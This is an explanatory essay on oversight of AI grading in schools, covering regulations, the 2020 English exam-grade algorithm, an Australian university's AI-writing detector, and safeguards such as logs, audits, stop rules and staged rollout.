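England's exam regulator, Ofqual, took a firmer position on marking in its April 2024 policy on AI, stating that using AI as the only marker of a student's work wouldn't comply with its rules, which require human judgement. These rules apply to qualifications Ofqual regulates, such as GCSEs and A levels, and not to teachers' marking of ordinary classwork. The policy doesn't rule out using AI to assist markers or check their work, so an exam board would still have to decide how independent of the AI its human markers should be.

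Model developers also set conditions in their terms of use. OpenAI's policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in education without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 treats academic testing, accreditation and admissions as high-risk uses. When such a use serves consumers directly, the customer must have a qualified professional review the output before it becomes final and must disclose that AI was involved.

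These rules are useful because they apply to schools even in countries with no law on AI grading. But they are terms between a developer and its customer, so a student generally can't enforce them. The developer also has little way of knowing whether a teacher read an essay before approving its score. In a dispute, such a rule may mainly protect the developer, which can point out that its terms required human review. That could shift blame towards the teacher, as in Elish's account, unless the school has given her what she needs to review the work properly.

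### Must review exist, or must it work?

None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers of AI grades must catch. They all require a person to be involved, but differ in how much more they require.

| Rule | Must a person be involved? | Must the involvement be effective? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Partly: the design must allow effective oversight, and overseers need competence, training, authority and support |
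| GDPR, Article 22 | Usually, for significant decisions, unless an exception applies | Partly: token involvement doesn't count |
| FERPA | No | No |
| California Education Code | Yes, the teacher determines the grade | No specific test of how she does so |
| Ofqual's 2024 policy | Yes, AI can't be the only marker | Partly: it requires human judgement |
| OpenAI's terms | Yes, for high-stakes decisions | No stated standard |
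| Anthropic's terms | Yes, for the high-risk uses they cover | Partly: the reviewer must be qualified |

The EU rules come closest to requiring review that works, but regulators will find them hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is hard to prove in a particular case, partly because there is often no known right answer to compare the decision with. They suggest that the technical standards being written for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

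For grading, such a standard could require schools or vendors to test reviewers with planted errors. English exam boards already test examiners who mark on screen in a similar way, by including answers with marks agreed by senior examiners among the answers they mark. The boards can stop an examiner from marking if their marks are too far off.

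## Why build accountability in before deployment?

Some safeguards work only if a school sets them up before it uses an AI system. For example, a school can't look up records the system didn't keep or enforce promises that aren't in the contract. But safeguards cost money and can delay a useful tool, so a school needs some idea of what it risks by leaving them until later. England's exam regulator and an Australian university both relied heavily on correcting mistakes afterwards, and both later abandoned their systems.

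### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England cancelled its summer exams and used a statistical model to set grades. The model was much simpler than today's language models and did not read any student's work. Still, the regulator, Ofqual, had to decide whether people should check individual results before students saw them. A school with an AI grader now faces the same decision.

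Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. For each subject, teachers estimated the grade each student would have got and ranked the students. The model predicted the spread of grades at each school from its past results in that subject, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. The ranking then determined who got which grade. If the model predicted two As in a history class of 20 and the teacher had proposed five, the top two students in her ranking kept their As and the other three dropped to a lower grade.

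Ofqual had a good reason to adjust the teachers' grades for A levels, the qualifications that students take at about 18 and universities use for admission. Without adjustment, the share of grades at A*, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9% in a year. But according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the model lowered the teacher's grade for 39.1% of 718,276 A-level entries, or about 281,000. It raised 2.2% and left 58.7% unchanged.

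Ofqual knew about two faults before results day. One was that the model could give bright students at historically low-attaining schools grades that were too low. Roger Taylor put this at about 0.2% of grades in his *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*. At A level that would be roughly 1,400 grades. Ofqual left these grades to the appeals process because it couldn't tell in advance which ones to change.

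The model also couldn't handle very small classes, so students in them kept their teachers' more generous grades. About 8% of A-level entries at private schools were in such classes, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges. The share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points at private schools and by 0.2 points at the colleges. Taylor maintained that the model still reduced private schools' advantage overall.

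Students got their results on 13 August. Two days later, according to a questioner at a House of Commons hearing, Ofqual published criteria for using mock exams in appeals and then retracted them. On 17 August it dropped its grading model, and each student received the higher of the model's grade and the teacher's. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, conceded in his *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results* that the process had caused more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve.

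By then universities had acted on the old grades. UCAS (2020), the university admissions service, found that about 15,000 of the 160,000 students in England with upgraded results had lost their first-choice place but now met its conditions. On 11 September, 13,050 of up to 15,000 such students across the UK had a place, though not necessarily at their first choice, and fewer than 1,500 still had none (Times Higher Education, *Most applicants secure university places after A-level U-turn*, 2020). The upgrades also brought back the grade inflation that the model was meant to prevent. The final share of A-level grades at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019.

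Checking individual grades before release would have solved only part of the problem. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) criticises the lack of such checks and says the outcry over grades far below teachers' predictions was foreseeable. With more time, exam boards could have asked schools for evidence about the oddest results before August instead of waiting for appeals, but most of the 281,000 lowered grades would have stayed in place. Taylor says that the public rejected the approach even where it worked as intended, and that a better algorithm wouldn't have been much more acceptable. If he is right, the decision to grade students this way at all needed more scrutiny than any other.

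### An AI detector at an Australian university

An AI-writing detector estimates how much of an essay a language model wrote. Turnitin, which makes a widely used plagiarism checker, released one in April 2023. Two weeks later, Australian Catholic University (ACU, 2023) told its staff that no university had been able to try the detector before its release. ACU's own tests suggested that the detector sometimes flagged honest work, so the university told staff not to accuse a student on its result alone. Such false alarms were relatively rare, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest essays would still flag 500 out of 50,000.

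ACU had people check misconduct cases at several points. In *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, ACU again told lecturers to include other evidence when they referred a student. An integrity officer then looked into the case before opening a full investigation.

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, an ABC News report (Bergin, 2025), cites internal documents that record nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. ACU called these figures "substantially overstated" but didn't give its own total. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, which would be around 1,500 if the internal total is right. Some referrals concerned other kinds of misconduct, and a dismissal can mean only that the evidence was too weak, so this figure doesn't show how many students were wrongly accused of using AI. ACU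 wouldn't disclose that number.

The university also said it immediately dismissed any case that rested only on the detector. But documents the ABC obtained indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. A paramedic student who asked for further evidence received a copy of the same assignment without the highlighting.

ACU took six months to clear Madeleine, a final-year nursing student. During the investigation her transcript read "results withheld", and she believes this is partly why she didn't get a graduate position. ACU has since said it regrets the effect on students, has sped up its investigations and no longer asks students for their internet search histories. ACU (2025) announced it would turn off the detector from 17 March, at first as a pilot. According to Bergin, the university had known about problems with the tool for more than a year.

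ACU's rule against relying on the detector alone was sound, but staff could ignore it. The university could have enforced it with a referral form that couldn't be submitted without a second piece of evidence. Someone would still have had to judge whether that evidence was good enough.

### Missing records and unreported errors

A school can mark an essay again later, but it can't always find out how the essay got its first score. The vendor may have replaced the model, the teacher may have edited the rubric, and a language model can score the same essay differently the second time. Unless the system saved the score the model originally proposed, the school can't tell whether a wrong score came from the model or the teacher.

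When a student complains about a grade, a teacher can re-mark her essay. A log of which model version graded each essay matters more to other students with the same problem. If a faulty version graded 200 essays, the log lets the school find all 200 in minutes. Without it, the school has to re-mark everything from that period or leave the other errors in place.

At ACU, access to the detector's reports depended on the vendor's product. In 2023 staff couldn't download a report as a PDF, and after 17 March 2025 they could no longer view the percentages. A student contesting an older finding may have needed a copy that someone had saved. Logs also carry risks, because they hold students' work and a school could misuse them to monitor teachers. A school should limit who can read the logs and delete them after the last appeal deadline.

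As with the Texas rescoring requests, complaints reveal only some errors. An AI grader might make 40 errors in a term, with 20 scores too high and 20 too low. If students report 30% of the scores that are too low and none that are too high, the school hears about six errors and misses 34.

Some faults would never lead to a complaint. Steven Swanson, an engineering teacher, built an AI grading tool that could return grades and comments before he had seen them. In *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (2026), he recalls a student saying that an encouraging comment had motivated him to redo an assignment. Swanson hadn't written or read the comment. Nothing in it was inaccurate, but the student thought his teacher had judged his work. Swanson removed the feature and now reviews every grade before a student sees it.

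Swanson also found that students readily tell him when the AI has made a mistake in grading, but rarely when he has. Telling students that an AI drafted their grades may therefore lead them to report more errors. But the mistakes he mentions all lost students points, for example when a screenshot cut off part of the page, so the students had an obvious reason to report them.

A random audit can find unreported errors after deployment, so such errors alone don't justify checking every output first. But the school has to arrange staff time and access to students' work for the audit in advance.

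### Contract terms

A school has the most bargaining power while the vendor still wants the sale. Once teachers have built their courses around a tool, the school can't easily threaten to stop using it. Mark Schneider of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out in Sequeira's *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (2026) that vendors also know more about their products than school districts do. The school district in Allentown, Pennsylvania, requires vendors to agree that it owns all chat logs and that they won't use student data to train AI models. New York City makes vendors disclose what their AI tools can do.

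For a grading tool, a school should also ask for searchable logs, notice before the vendor changes the model, and help reversing a faulty batch of changes. A small district may lack the bargaining power to get these terms at any stage. Joint agreements can help, such as California's standard privacy agreement, which vendors sign once for many districts.

Even a good contract offers little protection if the vendor goes out of business. Los Angeles paid $3 million for an AI chatbot from AllHere, which later filed for bankruptcy. A school should therefore regularly copy the logs to its own storage.

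Negotiating at purchase also misses features that the vendor adds later. Turnitin, for example, added its detector to tools that universities already used. A contract can require new AI features to stay off until the school turns them on. If the existing contract has no such term, the school can ask for one at renewal.

### Later decisions, and who pays for them

A wrong grade gets harder to correct as more people use it. The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?* describes the case of Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia who received a zero in 2023 after a detector flagged her paper. She disputed the finding. She had used Grammarly, a writing checker the university recommended. The zero lowered her grade average, and she lost her scholarship. If the zero was wrong, someone would have to raise the mark, recalculate her average and reopen the scholarship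 decision.

Even correcting the record can be difficult. *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* (Tan and Cheong) describes an Adelphi University student whose essay one detector rated as entirely AI-written and two others as entirely human. In January 2026 a New York court annulled the university's finding and ordered it removed from his record. Clearing a student also doesn't undo the months of worry. *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (Curtis and White, 2026) discusses how badly such accusations can affect students.

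A school could stop a doubtful grade from spreading by withholding it until someone has checked it. But Madeleine's transcript had a gap rather than a wrong grade, and she believes she missed out on a job because of it. A hold therefore needs a short deadline, especially when a student is about to graduate.

AI grading saves the school time, but students bear most of the harm from its errors. If a tool saves five minutes on each of 600 essays, teachers get 50 hours back. If 2% of the scores are wrong, 12 students are affected, and their losses don't appear in any budget. A school could reserve ten of the 50 hours for audits and appeals before counting the rest as savings.

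Money doesn't explain every failure, though. Ofqual used its model because there were no exams to mark, and it still left known faults to be corrected through appeals. Schools also bear some of the consequences of their own errors. ACU had more referrals than its staff could handle promptly.

### Objections to building it in first

Nobody can foresee every failure. Massachusetts tested its scoring engine on hundreds of thousands of answers, but a technical fault still produced wrong scores years later. A school could spend a year preparing and still miss the most important problem.

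A log and a working way to undo changes help with almost any fault once someone has found it. The failures in England and at ACU involved known problems. Ofqual had estimated how many grades would be anomalous, and ACU had warned its staff about false alarms, but neither had an adequate way to deal with these problems. Unforeseen faults are still difficult to handle, because someone has to notice them before a log can help, and an audit can easily miss a rare one.

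Preparation also delays help that students could use now. Swanson came back from two days of field trips to about 450 ungraded assignments. Without AI, he would have marked them as done or not done, and students who were practising something wrongly wouldn't have found out. Districts also can't test every product thoroughly. Sequeira cites an Instructure report that found American districts had access to an average of 3,001 digital tools.

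Schools can reduce the delay by starting small and saving the most thorough checks for grades that affect later decisions. Sumner County in Tennessee tried an AI reading tool for five days in one sixth-grade classroom, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms. Five days is long enough to find out whether a tool is usable, but far too short to find rare errors. Auditing is also a greater burden for small schools, because checking 300 scores takes as long in a school of 400 students as in a district of 40,000. Some small schools will reasonably decide that a good tool isn't worth the trouble, and their students will go without it.

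Teachers also make marking errors, and these continue while a school waits to deploy AI. If teachers get six scores in 100 wrong when working alone and four when reviewing AI drafts, waiting means two extra errors for every 100 scores given during the delay. A school should therefore measure the error rate of its current marking before it decides how accurate the AI has to be.

Ofqual similarly described its model's accuracy as broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking. In tests on 2019 data, the model put more than 90% of students within one grade of their actual result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. This was a loose standard, because a student can lose a university place over a single grade.

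One teacher's mistakes mostly affect only her own classes, whereas a faulty model can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of schools. That justifies closer monitoring of AI than of an individual teacher, but not rejecting a system that makes fewer errors than teachers do.

### When human oversight protects a bad system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policy documents, including 23 laws or proposed laws, and compared what human overseers are supposed to do under them with research on how people use algorithms.

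His argument starts from evidence that people are poor at reviewing algorithms' decisions, even with explanations and training, and often override them when they shouldn't, much like the tutors and radiologists in the experiments on reviewers. The task is also inherently awkward, because an agency usually adopts an algorithm believing it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

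If oversight doesn't work, Green argues, requiring it does harm in two ways. Officials feel safe adopting a system they would otherwise have rejected, and when it fails they can blame the person who was supposed to be checking it. In his example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by facial-recognition software. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

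Schools could make the same mistake. Pennsylvania's education department tells them to keep a human "in the loop" when they use AI for grading. A school could follow that advice even if its AI grades inaccurately and its teachers have no time to read the essays. Parents might then trust the grades more because a teacher had approved them.

Much of Green's evidence comes from tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where the reviewer can't know the answer. A teacher has a better chance of catching a mistake, because she has the whole essay and can mark it herself. But having the evidence in front of them wasn't enough for the Greek teachers. Green thinks some improvement is possible, for instance by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

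Under one proposal, an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. For a grading tool, much of that evidence could come from a trial in which teachers check grades containing planted errors. If teachers missed half of the errors in grades that decide placement, the school should fix the tool or drop it.

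Institutional approval can also become a formality. When Ofqual consulted the public on its plans for 2020, 89% of respondents agreed with the aims of its statistical approach. According to Taylor, all the teaching unions supported it too. Support collapsed once students saw their own grades. This only partly tested Green's proposal, because Ofqual didn't publish the complete method until results day. People had approved the aims without seeing how the model would affect particular students. A school board could avoid this problem by reviewing ten real essays from a trial, including some that the AI graded badly, and asking what would have happened to each student.

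### What to build in

Each use of AI needs a named owner with the power to switch it off. In England, responsibility was hard to pin down. Taylor wrote that the education secretary had chosen the approach, Ofqual had carried it out and the blame was collective. The Office for Statistics Regulation recommends defining the role of the person who commissions a model separately from that of the team that develops it. At ACU, an academic and union official complained that responsibility fell on whoever was teaching the class. In a school, the owner should be someone like a deputy head, who can change teachers' workloads as well as the software.

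For every score, the system should log:

- the student's work exactly as the model received it
- the proposed score and comment
- the versions of the model, its instructions and the rubric
- the final score, with who approved it and when
- any later change to the record, with the reason

Before launch, the owner should test the undo function by changing scores in some dummy records and reversing the changes. She also needs to check whatever depends on those scores, such as the course average, the transcript and automatic emails to parents. If a score goes back to 72 but the transcript still shows an average based on 62, the undo has failed.

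Before students receive their first grade, they should know how to appeal, including the deadline, the acceptable grounds and who will decide. Swanson and one of his school's administrators agreed that a teacher should re-grade contested work by hand. Ideally, that teacher wouldn't have seen the AI's score.

A stop rule sets out in advance what will make the school suspend the system. A single score in the wrong student's file could be enough. For ordinary grading errors, the rule needs a number. For example, the school could audit 100 released scores each month and stop if it finds four or more errors. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance that an audit triggers the rule is

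$$P(\text{stop}) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{100}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{100-k}$$

If a system's error rate is 1%, the rule has about a 2% chance of suspending it in a given month, so it would rarely stop a good system. If the error rate is 5%, the chance is 74% in one month and 93% over two. Suspending a system at three errors would raise the chance of catching the bad one in the first month to 88%, but it would also suspend the good one in about 8% of months.

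### Expanding the AI's role in stages

A school can start with a silent trial of an AI grader, in which the AI's scores affect nobody, and give the system more to do as the evidence improves. This is a middle option between banning the grader and giving it full control of the gradebook.

| Stage | What the AI does | Move forward if | Move back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Scores work that teachers mark as usual | It differs from teachers no more than they differ from each other | |
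| Advice | Drafts scores and comments for teachers | Teachers catch most planted errors | Teachers miss too many planted errors |
| Gated action | Prepares gradebook entries for a teacher to approve | Audits stay within the limit for a term and the undo works | An entry reaches the wrong record |
| Sampled review | Releases some outputs that people check only by random audit | | An audit triggers the stop rule |

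The silent trial should compare results for different groups of students. Janice Mak of Arizona State University told Sequeira about a middle school teacher who piloted an AI tool and found that it was misreading English learners or penalising them unfairly. The account is second-hand, but a school can check for the same fault by comparing the AI's scores for English learners with teachers' scores.

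Different kinds of work can be at different stages of review. Within a term, practice quizzes might need only a sample checked by a person, while grades that decide placement might always need a teacher's approval. Texas and Massachusetts already review samples for high-stakes tests, but their samples are far larger than a single school could check.

When the vendor changes the model, the school should go back to the silent trial. It can run the new version on essays saved from the first trial, which takes hours instead of a term. Moving back to an earlier stage is harder once teachers rely on the time the agent saves them, so the school should write down the conditions for moving back before the agent starts saving them time. Swanson moved back when he gave up automatic release and returned to approving each grade.

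These stages are an unproven precaution. Neither the English grades nor the ACU detector went through anything like them, so the two cases can't show how many errors the stages would have prevented.

### One wrong grade, with and without these safeguards

Suppose a vendor updates its grading model in November, and the new version sometimes misses evidence in footnotes. It grades 110 history essays at one school and marks 11 too low. One of the 11 belongs to Leila, who gets 62 instead of 72.

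At a school without safeguards, the teacher approves Leila's score along with the rest of the class. Her course mark falls, and in January she misses a place in an advanced class. In February she compares her essay with a friend's and complains. The teacher re-marks the essay and enters 72, but the advanced class is full. Without a log, the teacher has no reason to connect the mistake with the November update, so the other ten students keep their wrong scores.

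At a school with safeguards, the vendor has to announce the update, and the school tests the new version on its saved essays. If enough of them have evidence in footnotes, the school will probably find the fault before it affects any student. If none do, Leila's teacher may still catch the error when she reviews the draft.

Suppose she misses it. Each month another teacher marks a random tenth of the essays without seeing their scores. The sample has only a 10% chance of including Leila's essay, but about a 70% chance of including at least one of the 11 misgraded essays. A ten-point gap between the two scores on any of them leads the owner to the footnotes. The owner uses the log to find the 110 essays that the new version graded, 40 of which have footnotes. At five minutes each, teachers can recheck those 40 in under three and a half hours. The school corrects all 11 scores in December and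 tells the counsellor before she fills the advanced class.

Leila has still spent a few weeks believing that she did badly. If hers had been the only wrong score, the audit would have had a one-in-ten chance of finding it, and she would probably have had to notice the mistake herself.
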